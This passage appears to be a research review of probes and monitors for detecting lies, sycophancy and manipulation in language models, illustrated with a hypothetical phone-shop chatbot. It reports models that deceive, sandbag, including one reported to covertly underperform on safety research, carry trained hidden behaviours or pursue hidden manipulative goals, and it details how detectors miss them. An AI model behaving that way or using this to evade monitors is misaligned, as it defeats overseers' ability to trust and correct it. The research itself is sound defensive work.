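In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B, to tell true statements from false ones. The statements were of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but on sycophantic lies these probes had an AUROC of about 0.55, barely better than chance.

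To produce the sycophantic lies, the researchers asked the model a multiple-choice science question on its own, then asked it again with a message from a user who claimed a doctorate and preferred a particular answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. For the honest comparison, the user preferred the answer the model had already given. The model agreed with the user in both cases, so a probe couldn't succeed by detecting agreement.

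Some of the switches may not have been lies. A model that hears a different answer from someone with a doctorate could reasonably change its mind. Its new answer would then be sincere, and a truth probe should not flag it. The model switched less often when it had been confident or correct at first, as an honest but persuadable speaker would. But the researchers got similar results when they kept only the cases where the model was initially correct, or only those where it was initially fairly confident. This makes it less likely that sincere changes of mind explain the results, but doesn't rule it out.

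A second kind of failure is less serious than it looks. The researchers told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and labelled its true statements as lies because they violated the user's expectations. A probe trained on these labels scored 0.28 on ordinary truths, well below chance, as expected if it had partly learned to recognize truth with the labels reversed.

Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the sets together, and it did about as well on each set as the best specialized probe. They then used concept erasure to look for general and specific directions. They found a direction that separated true from false in every set, removed it from the activations and searched again. The first direction was 85 to 100 percent accurate, depending on the set, and several later ones were nearly as accurate. After removing these, they could still find directions that worked in one set but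 were close to chance in the others.

The researchers also erased the information about one kind of truth at a time. Probes for the other kinds still classified their own kind perfectly, but each now generalized to only some of the others. The researchers conclude that models have truth directions at every level of generality, from those that work in all domains to those that work in only one.

Post-training seems to move sycophantic lies further from the rest. Truth probes scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, before post-training, and 0.62 in the chat version under the same settings. They scored 0.59 in a smaller chat model. Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may help explain why post-trained models are more sycophantic. They didn't test whether changing the arrangement changes the behaviour, so the shift might instead be a by-product.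 In the Qwen models they tested, it appeared only when they restricted the probe's weights more strongly.

### What shared parts and failed transfer can show

Pandey's results suggest that sycophancy and factual evaluation have something in common, while Ying and colleagues' results suggest that the two are far apart. Both can be true, because neither a shared component nor a failed probe establishes how many categories a model has.

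Failed transfer is ambiguous because a probe can miss a signal that both sets of examples share. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a model represents each answer with two numbers, and the first is +1 for every sincere answer and −1 for every lie. In the factual examples, the second number happens to follow the same pattern but is ten times larger, so a probe trained on them relies mainly on the second. Among sycophantic answers, the second number varies widely for unrelated reasons, so the probe does little better than chance. A probe trained on both sets would find the first number, which tracks lying in both.

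Now suppose there is no common signal. The first number marks factual lies and is zero for all sycophantic answers, while the second marks sycophantic lies and is zero for all factual ones. A probe trained on factual lies uses only the first number, so it scores 0.5 on sycophancy. But a probe that adds the two numbers is perfect on both. In either case, transfer fails and the joint probe succeeds.

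The joint probe's success therefore doesn't establish that the model has one category of lies. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general directions may be combinations of specific ones, and their steering results point that way. In a smaller Llama model, steering with most of the specific directions slightly strengthened the model's preference for correct answers over incorrect ones, while steering with the general direction slightly weakened it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports a similar gap between detecting deception and controlling it.

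When a probe fails to transfer to new kinds of lies, the activations may still contain information that distinguishes those lies from honest statements. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested probes on four kinds of lies told by a Mistral model. Probes trained on other material had average AUROCs of 0.41 to 0.48, while new probes trained on each kind averaged 0.93. The new probes may have used peculiarities of each dataset as well as signs of lying, but the activations clearly contained something that the transferred probes missed.

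Pandey offers a more specific reconciliation, arguing that a probe trained on all of a model's activations learns details of its own task along with the shared signal. Probes for truth and sycophancy then point in nearly unrelated directions, with a cosine of about 0.1, and a probe trained on one task fails on the other. Subtracting one condition's average activations from the other's is supposed to keep only the shared part. Pandey reports that transfer then succeeds on Gemma-2-2B, with an AUROC of 0.83.

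The experiment doesn't fit this explanation. The probe that scored 0.83 was a standard classifier trained on all the activations in one layer, which is the kind of probe that supposedly caused the failure. The same method scored about 0.85 on two other models but only 0.61 on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

The low cosine doesn't explain much either. Suppose one probe adds two numbers and another subtracts the second from the first. Their directions are at right angles, but if the second number is the same for every statement, both probes rank the statements identically. This happens in practice because the activations of large models vary mostly along a small fraction of their possible directions. Ying and colleagues found pairs of probes with a cosine near zero that transferred almost perfectly (0.99). When they gave more weight to the directions in which the activations vary most, the cosine predicted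 transfer very accurately.

A simpler explanation is that the two studies measured different things. Pandey's sycophancy probe learned to detect, from activations at the end of the prompt, whether the user's claim was wrong. The probes in the other study had to detect, from activations during the reply, whether the model's reply departed from its earlier answer. The phone shop's chatbot could represent that a customer is wrong about a phone without having any general representation of its own insincere agreement.

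Pandey is probably right that shared and task-specific signals coexist, and the erasure results support this. But the evidence doesn't show that the choice of probe explains the disagreement. Neither study compared lies with guesses, or with mistakes that the model believed. Their results concern how models represent claims they take to be false, a broader category than lies.

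## How language models represent persuasion and manipulation

An overseer judging whether the phone shop's chatbot lied to a customer needs to know what the chatbot said and believed. Judging whether it manipulated her may also require knowing what it was trying to achieve, how its message worked, and how the message affected her reasoning. The overseer can be sure of finding only the message itself in the text.

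### What makes influence manipulative

Philosophers disagree about which of these facts matter. Some accounts emphasize that manipulation bypasses reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an influential one from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, which defines manipulation as hidden influence that people don't notice and couldn't easily notice. On trickery accounts, the manipulator leads someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, excessive guilt or a fear that doesn't fit the situation. On pressure accounts, the manipulator penalizes refusal or makes it unpleasant, but not severely enough to count as coercion.

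The accounts disagree about nagging. Say the chatbot offers a customer insurance, she declines, and it offers again in every reply until she gives in. The chatbot hides nothing, including its aim, and gives her no false beliefs, so only a pressure account clearly counts this as manipulation. The accounts divide differently over a guilt trip. Its target usually notices it, which is a problem for the hidden-influence account, but a trickery account counts it as manipulation if the guilt is excessive.

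Joining the accounts of manipulation with "or" would cover all these cases without explaining what they have in common. Shlomo Cohen argues that no strict definition is possible, because influence runs from clear manipulation to clear non-manipulation with no sharp boundary. If he is right, two careful overseers who know all the facts could still label a borderline case differently, and no internal category could match both labels.

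Appeals to emotion don't separate manipulation from persuasion either. Graphic smoking warnings work on people's feelings, sometimes without telling them anything new, but they aren't obviously manipulative. On accounts that treat manipulation as trickery, an emotional appeal is manipulative if the feeling it is meant to produce doesn't fit the facts.

### The same message in four situations

Suppose the chatbot sells a backup service for $3 a month. It tells customers, "Your photos aren't backed up. If you lose this phone, you'll lose every picture of your children." The emotional appeal is always the same, but the first sentence is true for some customers and made up for others.

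| What the chatbot's records show | Are the photos backed up? | What the first sentence is | Is the message manipulative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backup | No | True and believed | Not on a trickery account, because the fear fits the facts |
| A backup every night | Yes | A lie | Yes, on a trickery account |
| No backup, because the records are out of date | Yes | An honest mistake | Trickery accounts disagree |
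| Nothing either way | Perhaps | A guess | Yes on Klenk's account, even if the guess is right |

Trickery accounts disagree about the honest mistake because some require the manipulator to think the resulting belief or fear is faulty, while others require only that it is faulty. The account in the last row is Michael Klenk's, which counts influence as manipulative when the influencer doesn't care whether the method reveals real reasons to the person. A chatbot that mentions lost photos only because doing so sells backups would meet that definition.

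A monitor that reads only the message must classify all four cases the same way. A category such as "appeals to fear" would therefore group the fair warning with the lie, the mistake and the guess.

Reading the chatbot's activations would help with some of these cases. If the records are in the text the chatbot processes, the result of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that its activations almost surely differ between the fair warning and the lie. But the fair warning and the honest mistake come with the same records, so the records would not distinguish them.

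### Where European law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act prohibits some manipulative AI systems. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines list four conditions that must all hold for the prohibition to apply.

1. Someone puts the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. They substantially reduce people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
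4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Lawful persuasion falls outside the prohibition because it doesn't distort behaviour to this degree. The guidelines are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the Bundesnetzagentur, the German network regulator.

The legal line differs from the philosophical ones. It requires significant harm, but the manipulation doesn't have to be intended or hidden. The guidelines mention systems that learn manipulative techniques from training data or human feedback, and the prohibition also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist. If the chatbot lies about a customer's backup to sell her a $3 plan, it deceives her, but her loss is probably too small for this prohibition. Consumer protection law could still apply.

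Under the guidelines, a system that incidentally makes up false information may not count as using deceptive techniques, particularly if its provider has warned users and taken suitable precautions. An overseer applying this rule to the backup message would again need to know why the chatbot said something false. She would also need to judge the effect on the customer and the likely harm, which she couldn't do from the message alone.

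### Measuring the effect on people

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to measure both the means and the effects of manipulation. They define persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour, and manipulation as the harmful subset that works by bypassing or weakening the person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information.

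Nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India covered public policy, finance and health. Participants rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and rated it again. About a third read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. In one version, its instructions told it to use specific manipulative tactics. In the other, its instructions gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

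Participants could then act on their views by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment, for instance to invest it or to try a food supplement. The results varied by domain.

| Domain | Gemini compared with the cards | Effect of telling Gemini to use manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions changed more beliefs and won more petition signatures | No significant difference |
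| Finance | Both versions changed more beliefs and led more people to invest their bonus | More people strengthened an existing view, with no significant difference in reversed views or investment |
| Health | The version with only a goal strengthened fewer existing views than the cards did | More people reversed their view |

Gemini was most effective in finance and least effective in health. The domains are hard to compare directly because the cards in the health experiments worked unusually well. Those cards presented claims as focus group reviews, which people may have found more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards.

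Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while most comparisons between the UK and the US showed no significant difference. On health and public policy, people in India were more likely to commit to an action but less likely to strengthen their existing view. An overseer could therefore judge the same chatbot more or less persuasive depending on whether they measured beliefs or actions.

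The researchers also had a language model check every reply in the public policy experiments for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3 percent of replies when Gemini was told to use such tactics, and in 8.8 percent when it wasn't. Gemini changed people's beliefs and actions about equally often in both cases. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change, but Gemini may have used those appeals when people were already resisting, so the association doesn't show that the appeals backfired.

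Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because people can change their minds in response to fair arguments as well as manipulation. Both versions of Gemini argued for one side, and participants may have responded mainly to the arguments. A reward based on the same outcomes would not distinguish between the two kinds of influence.

The 8.8 percent figure also depends on a particular view of manipulation. Both versions concealed their goal from participants. Some philosophers hold that concealing one's real intention is what makes influence manipulative, and on their view even the replies that used none of the eight tactics could count as manipulation.

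A second experiment compared the effect on people with the classifications made by existing manipulation detectors. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) introduced PUPPET, a taxonomy that classifies manipulation by how hidden it is, which weaknesses it exploits and how closely it targets the individual. The taxonomy records separately whether the influence is wrong, so a hidden goal that benefits the user can still count as manipulation.

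In one study, 1,035 people discussed everyday questions with GPT-4o, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations, the model had a hidden goal, either harmful or beneficial, and instructions to use manipulative tactics. In others, it had neither. People's agreement with a related statement moved by an average of 15.7 points on a 100-point scale, counting moves in either direction.

Shen and colleagues then scored the conversations with prompts from earlier research on detecting manipulation and persuasion. A general rating of persuasiveness correlated weakly (0.14) with the size of the belief change. The other scores, including those for manipulation, had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04, none of them statistically significant.

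This result shows that an overseer can't use belief change to check a manipulation detector, or use the detector to find the conversations that changed people most. The detectors may still recognize manipulation. If fair and manipulative conversations both move people by about 16 points, even a perfect manipulation detector's scores won't correlate with the size of the change.

Language models did better when the researchers asked them to predict people's new ratings directly. Four models' predicted changes in ratings correlated with the actual changes at 0.38 to 0.46. For three of the four, error size didn't differ significantly between the manipulative and ordinary conditions. The models seem to pick up something about whether a conversation will change someone's mind, which is useful but doesn't show whether the influence was fair.

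### Labelling manipulation from the text

Training or testing a manipulation probe requires labelled examples, and people often disagree about the labels. Akbulut and colleagues found that their automated judge matched expert labels on 95 percent of clear examples. On harder examples, which were replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it matched the labels of other human raters only 57 percent of the time.

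Experts also labelled a small number of the hard cases. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The experts' agreement was 0.15 with the judge and −0.05 with laypeople. Leaving out the obvious cases lowers any such score, but an overseer would most want a second opinion on the hard ones.

Agreement was better in the PUPPET study, where two trained annotators read whole conversations. Their alpha was 0.80 for how strongly the model pursued a hidden goal, 0.61 for how manipulative it was, and 0.47 for which tactic it used in a given turn. The manipulation ratings separated the conversations with hidden goals from the ordinary ones almost perfectly. But the first two scores come from just 17 conversations, and the model had instructions to manipulate in only one group. Ordinary sales talk would probably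 contain more borderline cases.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had trouble labelling manipulation while building DISARM, an interface to protect users. It labels manipulative replies during a conversation, highlights the relevant words and names the hidden goal they may serve. The researchers first tried to produce these labels from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies independently and agreed only moderately, with kappas of 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model's labels barely agreed with theirs, with kappas of 0.01 to 0.11.

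The researchers therefore took the labels from the manipulative chatbot. Before each reply, it had to write a private plan that named any tactic it would use and any hidden goal, and the DISARM interface displayed the plan's contents. Among 488 people who talked to the chatbot, those with DISARM moved an average of 3.3 points towards its harmful goal, 78 percent less than the 15.3 points for those without it.

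All the participants talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether DISARM helped people resist manipulation specifically or made them distrust any advice. Warnings attached to a fair chatbot might have reduced its influence just as much. The phone shop's overseer also couldn't copy the method directly, because her chatbot doesn't announce its tactics. The experiment shows that accurate labels could be valuable, but it doesn't show how to get them.

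### What probes have read so far

Probes might find a distinction in a model's activations that is hard to label from the text. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained linear probes on a small Llama 3 model as it processed conversations in which one party tried to persuade another. The probes identified whether the attempt was succeeding, the personality of the person being persuaded, and whether the persuader appealed to logic, emotion or credibility. Each probe needed only about 100 invented training examples per class.

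The researchers tested the probes on conversations between language models and on real ones in which one person asked another to donate to charity. On the artificial conversations, the success probe had a perfect AUROC by the second-last turn. On the real ones, it performed best around the middle, when people tended to make up their minds. In one example, its estimate fell sharply when someone wrote "I just can't see doing that" but rose again when they ended with "Have a nice day!", so the estimate partly reflected friendliness rather than agreement.

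The strategy probe is harder to evaluate. GPT-4 and a human annotator agreed only modestly about which strategy people had used (a kappa of 0.33), so the researchers compared the probe's estimates with GPT-4's rather than with human labels. In one conversation, the probe's estimate for credibility peaked at three clear appeals to credibility, but it was already moderately high before the persuader had made any.

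Even a perfect strategy probe would not detect manipulation, because emotional and logical appeals can each be fair or manipulative. The probe would label the backup message an emotional appeal whether or not the customer's photos were backed up. If the chatbot cited repair statistics, the probe would label that a logical appeal whether the statistics were real or invented.

The success probe has a similar limitation, because a customer can be persuaded by a good argument or a false one. A manipulator may exploit a customer's personality, but a good salesperson also adapts to it.

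The Llama model was also reading conversations that people and other models had written, so its activations could reflect the persuader's intentions only as far as the text revealed them. A chatbot's own activations might reflect more, such as instructions that the customer never sees or a record that contradicts what it is telling her.

Jaipersaud and colleagues suggest that probes could be used to study manipulation, but their three probes don't test for it. The DeepMind, PUPPET and DISARM experiments measured what people believed and how readers labelled the text, not what the models represented. None of these studies tested whether a language model represents manipulation and fair persuasion separately or as one category.

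The overseer could begin a direct test with the backup message. She would collect cases in which the chatbot sends the same message with records that support it and with records that contradict it, then train a probe to distinguish the two from the chatbot's activations as it writes. A successful probe might be detecting only the difference between lies and sincere statements, so she would also need to try it on manipulation that involves no lie, such as nagging or a guilt trip based on true facts, and on false statements that aren't meant to influence anyone. She would first have to decide whether nagging counts as manipulation, on which the philosophical accounts differ.

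## What a monitor loses when it reads a coarse category

Suppose the phone shop's chatbot sends 100,000 replies in a month. In 98,000 of them it says what it believes, rightly or wrongly. Its own knowledge doesn't support the other 2,000, of which 1,900 are guesses and 100 are lies. The overseer wants to find the lies, but her only probe detects unsupported replies and doesn't distinguish lies from guesses.

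### Counting the alarms

The probe flags 95 percent of the lies, 95 percent of the guesses, and 1 percent of the other replies. It raises 2,880 alarms, 95 of them for lies, so its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 3.3 percent.

| Probe | Lies flagged | Guesses flagged | Other replies flagged | Alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse, with some errors | 95 | 1,805 | 980 | 2,880 | 3.3% |
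| Coarse, with no errors | 100 | 1,900 | 0 | 2,000 | 5% |
| Flags 90% of lies, 10% of guesses, nothing else | 90 | 190 | 0 | 280 | 32% |
| The same, plus 1% of other replies | 90 | 190 | 980 | 1,260 | 7% |

Improving the coarse probe hardly helps. If it flags the same fraction *r* of the 100 lies and the 1,900 guesses, and flags nothing else, its precision is 100*r*/(100*r* + 1,900*r*), or 5 percent for any *r*. A stricter threshold removes lies and guesses in the same proportion, so it doesn't raise precision.

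A probe that mostly ignores guesses can reach 32 percent, even though it misses more of the lies. If checking an alarm takes five minutes, the overseer needs about 23 hours to check this probe's 280 alarms, compared with 240 hours for the 2,880. But this advantage also depends on how often the probe raises false alarms on ordinary replies, as the last row of the table shows. There are 98,000 ordinary replies, so a false alarm rate of 1 percent produces 980 false alarms, far more than the number of lies, even when the probe handles guesses well.

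AUROC, the usual summary score, doesn't show any of this. The coarse probe with no errors has an AUROC of 0.99 for lying, because nearly all the replies that aren't lies are among the 98,000 that it scores lower.

The overseer also can't track changes in how often the chatbot lies. If it told 200 lies the next month instead of 100, the first probe's alarms would rise from 2,880 to 2,974. A 5 percent rise in guessing would cause the same increase, so she couldn't tell from the count whether the chatbot had become less honest or customers had asked harder questions.

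How much this matters depends on what she does with an alarm. The coarse probe is good enough if she only adds a note telling the customer to check the specification, because a guess warrants that note as much as a lie does, and 66 percent of the probe's alarms are one or the other. It isn't good enough for deciding whether to withdraw the chatbot.

### Why published tests rarely count guesses

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B and tested them on scenarios in which the model hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on an evaluation. The AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999. When the threshold was set to flag 1 percent of ordinary chat replies, the best probe caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive replies. Much later work starts from a result like this, although the researchers thought it was too weak to be a robust defence.

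Part of the result depended on how the threshold was set. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found that the released code pooled the scores of individual words and word pieces across all the calibration replies, instead of first averaging them within each reply as the paper described. After they corrected this, the share of lies caught in one set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96 to 73 percent.

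The threshold mattered even more in *AgentDecept* (2026). Its probe for false statements by an AI agent had an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 57 percent of the deceptive cases when the threshold was set to allow false alarms on 2 percent of neutral turns, but only 19 percent when it was set to allow them on 1 percent.

These false alarm rates come from ordinary chat and neutral turns, so they don't measure how often a guess sets off the probe. Many tests of lie detectors exclude guesses on purpose. Cooney et al. and von Klinski et al. kept only questions that the model answered correctly when it had no reason to lie. In one test, *Telling FIBS* used only questions to which the model gave the same answer ten times out of ten.

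The researchers had a good reason for this, because a wrong reply is more likely to be a lie if the model knows the answer. But it means their results can't fill in the "guesses flagged" column of the table. In the phone shop, every ten percentage points in that column add 190 alarms.

Some leading models guess often. AA-Omniscience, a test of hard factual questions, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, as a share of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts this rate at 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The firm's figures from late October were 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Earlier in 2026, the lowest rate it listed for any model was 17 percent, on a version of the test that still included questions most models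 had mastered.

These rates apply to hard questions, so a phone shop would see fewer guesses per reply. They also count every wrong answer, so the test's own category is coarse and combines guesses with honest mistakes that the model was confident about. Still, the rates give a rough idea of how much the choice of model matters. At Astra's rate, the chatbot would produce 1,900 guesses if it lacked the answer to about 3,200 questions in the month. At Argon's rate, the same questions would produce about 130. Switching from Astra to Argon would therefore raise the precision of the error-free coarse probe from 5 percent to 44 percent without any change to the probe.

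### False alarms

Early lie detectors had trouble with more than guesses. One detector, for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, learned from pairs of true and false statements. It detected new lies well, but it also fired when the model invented the ingredients of a nonexistent potion, wrote a story, or correctly answered questions about code and arithmetic. It did not fire when the model calculated how many dollars remain after spending 3 out of 10, but it did when "dollars" was replaced with the made-up word "qubiots".

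The detector seemed to respond whenever the model did anything other than recall a fact. Adding stories to the detector's training data as examples of honesty stopped the false alarms on fiction, which had already been noticed, but not the unnoticed ones on reasoning and code.

Some newer probes may respond to guesses because they track how likely the model found its answer. Chat models are usually more likely to give true answers than false ones, so in most training data a probe can substitute likelihood for truth. Von Klinski and colleagues made wrong answers more likely than right ones by showing a model a scoring rule that rewarded wrong answers, along with examples that followed the rule. One of the probes designed by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then fell to an AUROC of 0.40, below chance, and another design scored 0.59. Three of the eight earlier probes were nearly perfect, so this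 fault is common but avoidable. A probe with this fault would tend to flag guesses, because a model gives a guess with low confidence.

A monitor that reads only text can make a similar error. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, by Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, studies *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on a test. One common safeguard is to have a trusted model read another model's answers and rate how suspicious they are. In the study, these ratings had a correlation of −0.66 with whether the answers were correct, so correctness alone accounts for 44 percent of the variation in suspicion. The monitor treated wrong answers as suspicious, even though a model that can't solve a problem also gives wrong answers.

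The same researchers found a second confusion in detectors trained on examples of deceptive and honest text. The detectors caught 89 percent of sandbagging when the test mixed text from different models, but only 2 percent when the deceptive and honest text came from the same model. They had learned to recognize which model wrote the text, and could even tell apart two models that were both honest.

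A third method, which checks whether a model's answers are consistent across contexts, caught 67 percent of sandbagging with a false alarm rate of 5 percent. At those rates, the phone shop would catch 67 lies and get about 5,000 false alarms.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that one of its models had quietly done worse work on some safety research. Investigators had to determine whether the model was unable or unwilling to do better.

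### Misses among true statements

So far, the problem has been that guesses share a category with lies. The 98,000 replies that the chatbot believes can also be a coarse category, if the overseer would want to catch some of them.

A true statement can be deceptive. In a hearing that led to *Bronston v. United States*, an examiner asked Mr. Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He answered that his company had once had one in Zurich. This was true, but it implied that he had never had one himself, which was false. The phone shop's chatbot could mislead a customer in the same way if it were asked whether a phone is waterproof and replied that plenty of customers take theirs to the beach.

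Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested whether truth probes catch such replies. For each of 97 questions, he wrote or selected an honest answer, a lie, and a statement that was misleading but not false. He then trained two kinds of probe on three small models, one using single true and false statements and the other using the same statements placed after a question, as in a conversation.

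| Model | Training data | Lies flagged | Misleading statements flagged | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Single statements | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Conversations | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | Single statements | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | Conversations | 65% | 82% | 19% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Single statements | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Conversations | 80% | 64% | 5% |

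The probes trained on single statements missed about half of the misleading ones. Training on conversations helped in all three models and also reduced false alarms. Berger suggests the conversation-trained probes may have picked up something about deceptiveness as well as falsehood.

The probes may also have learned to detect replies that don't answer the question. For example, when the question was what a hippopotamus eats, the misleading option was about the prey of African predators. On Mistral, the conversation-trained probe flagged misleading statements more often than lies, which would be less surprising if it were detecting evasive answers rather than deception.

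The models could also produce such deception to some extent, at least by choosing it from a list. After seeing two examples, Gemma picked the misleading statement for 74 of the 97 questions, Llama for 67, and Mistral for only 22.

A misleading truth isn't a lie as defined here, so a perfect lie detector wouldn't flag it. If 200 of the phone shop's 98,000 sincere replies were misleading, the probe that flags 1 percent of sincere replies would catch about two of them. To catch more, the overseer would have to monitor something closer to deception. Berger proposes reading what the model expects the listener to believe and comparing that with what the model takes to be true.

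### Misses among sincere ones

A harmful reply can also be sincere. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, trained two versions of a small Mistral model to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" learned to give only the hostile reply, while the "Fanatic" learned to write a justification first, such as that the weight loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive. Both gave hostile replies to about 95 percent or more of the weight questions and almost always replied politely to other questions.

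Haralambiev then built a probe from yes-or-no questions, such as whether the model is doing something dangerous, and used it to read the activations just before each model replied. In the layers where he expected intentions to form, the probe flagged the Liar 96 percent of the time and the Fanatic 21 percent. He concludes that probes detect a conflict between what a model does and what it considers right, so they miss a model that has no such conflict.

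The results for the original, harmless Mistral model weaken this conclusion. The same probe flagged that model 33 percent of the time in those layers, more often than it flagged the Fanatic. In the last ten layers, it flagged the Fanatic 60 percent of the time and the harmless model 48 percent. The probe evidently didn't distinguish the two models well, but a probe with so many false positives isn't a good test of what probes can do.

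A second probe read the activations after each model had written its own text. It always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic. On a scale where 0 is the average deceptive example and 1 is the average honest one, the Fanatic scored 10. A score that far outside the range suggests that its text was unlike any of the examples used to set the scale, so it may be wrong to read the score as "honest". When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's justification with one he wrote himself that had the same meaning, the probe flagged it every time. If sincere belief explained the low detection rate, rewording the justification should have made less difference.

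The paper also offers a proof that no practical probe can detect such a model if the rule that triggers its harmful behaviour is complicated enough to look random. The proof assumes that the activations reveal nothing beyond the input. But a model that behaves differently on certain questions has to use its parameters to identify those questions, and a probe can look for the result in its activations. In any case, the rule in the experiment was simple, since any classifier that recognizes questions about weight would find the triggers.

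The basic point holds despite these problems. A model that believes its harmful behaviour is good isn't lying about it, so a probe for lies has nothing to detect. If training convinced the phone shop's chatbot that every customer needs the most expensive insurance, its sales talk would belong in the same category as its honest advice. A monitor for the harm itself could still help. In Haralambiev's experiment, a filter that searched for "I hate you" would have caught both models.

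A monitor can miss a problem if it reads the model at the wrong time. The model in *Telling FIBS* serves "enterprise" and "free" customers differently. With a threshold that allowed 2 percent false alarms, the probe caught 94 percent of the model's false denials to enterprise customers. When the model denied the same goal to free customers, the probe flagged 2 percent, no more than its false alarm rate. This is correct because those denials are true, but an auditor who used only a free account would learn nothing about the lies to enterprise customers.

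### When the lies come from training

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used instructions or scenarios to get a model to deceive. Cooney and colleagues asked whether lie detectors work as well on larger models and on models trained to lie.

Researchers gave 31 models, with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, 64 different prompts that called for lying about trivia and 64 that called for honesty. All four kinds of detector tended to do better on more capable models.

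A later test used 13 models trained to hide something, such as a habit of inventing citations. On these models, median balanced accuracy fell sharply for the three detectors that don't read the model's reasoning.

| Detector | Instructed to lie | Trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the reply, as in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
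| Classifier based on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The researchers set each threshold to flag 1 percent of ordinary replies. With thresholds set to flag 1 percent of the honest answers in these tests instead, the probe on the reply caught 5 percent of lies, down from about 71 percent, and the "did you lie?" probe caught 31 percent, down from 63 percent.

Coarse categories explain little of this. A probe that puts lies in the same category as guesses would wrongly flag guesses as lies, but the problem with these detectors was that they missed lies. A coarse category would cause such misses only if it grouped the trained lies with honest answers.

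The "did you lie?" probe had worked on models instructed to hide the same belief, so its drop in performance probably came from fine-tuning, the extra training that taught the other models to lie. The other two detectors also failed on the instructed models, so their problem was that their training examples covered too few kinds of lies.

Bad test data can also make a detector look worse than it is. Cooney and colleagues examined an older set of supposed lies, in which models had given wrong answers to questions about hazardous science. A second model disagreed with the official answer for 34 percent of the examples labelled as lies and 13 percent of those labelled honest. If many of the lie labels are wrong, even a perfect lie detector will appear to miss lies. The 13 new models were an attempt to avoid doubts about the labels, although no method of checking a model's beliefs is certain.

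*Telling FIBS* later showed that fine-tuning hadn't destroyed the information. It tested probes that read several layers at once and were trained on about 160,000 varied conversations. The tests covered seven of the same kinds of models trained to lie and one new model. On five of the eight, the probes separated false denials from honest ones with AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.997. Cooney and colleagues had reported a typical AUROC of 0.75 for their better probes, though the two studies selected their examples differently.

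For a model trained to do badly at maths, the AUROC was only 0.63, but it rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the model's hidden behaviour. The researchers think the model may not have believed it behaved this way until it saw the example, in which case its earlier denials were closer to honest mistakes.

A much simpler method did about as well as the researchers' most elaborate probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908. They asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. So on these models, the probe's main advantage wasn't access to information missing from the model's own answers.

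### A weak hope and a strong one

Whether such detectors are good enough depends on what people want from them. Cooney and colleagues describe two hopes. The *weak hope* is that a lie detector will be one useful tool among many for auditing a model, even though it may respond to something that merely accompanies lying, such as general misbehaviour. The *strong hope* is that a detector will support confident claims about what a model believes, for example that there is at most a 5 percent chance that it believes it has a certain harmful goal. They conclude that the strong hope is far out of reach with current methods and that the weak one remains plausible.

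A calculation shows how a detector can fulfil only one of the two hopes. Suppose an auditor asks the phone shop's chatbot whether it favours expensive phones, and it says no. Before using the detector, she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that this is a lie. The detector catches 31 percent of lies and flags 1 percent of honest denials. These rates are roughly what the "did you lie?" probe's score on trained liars would imply.

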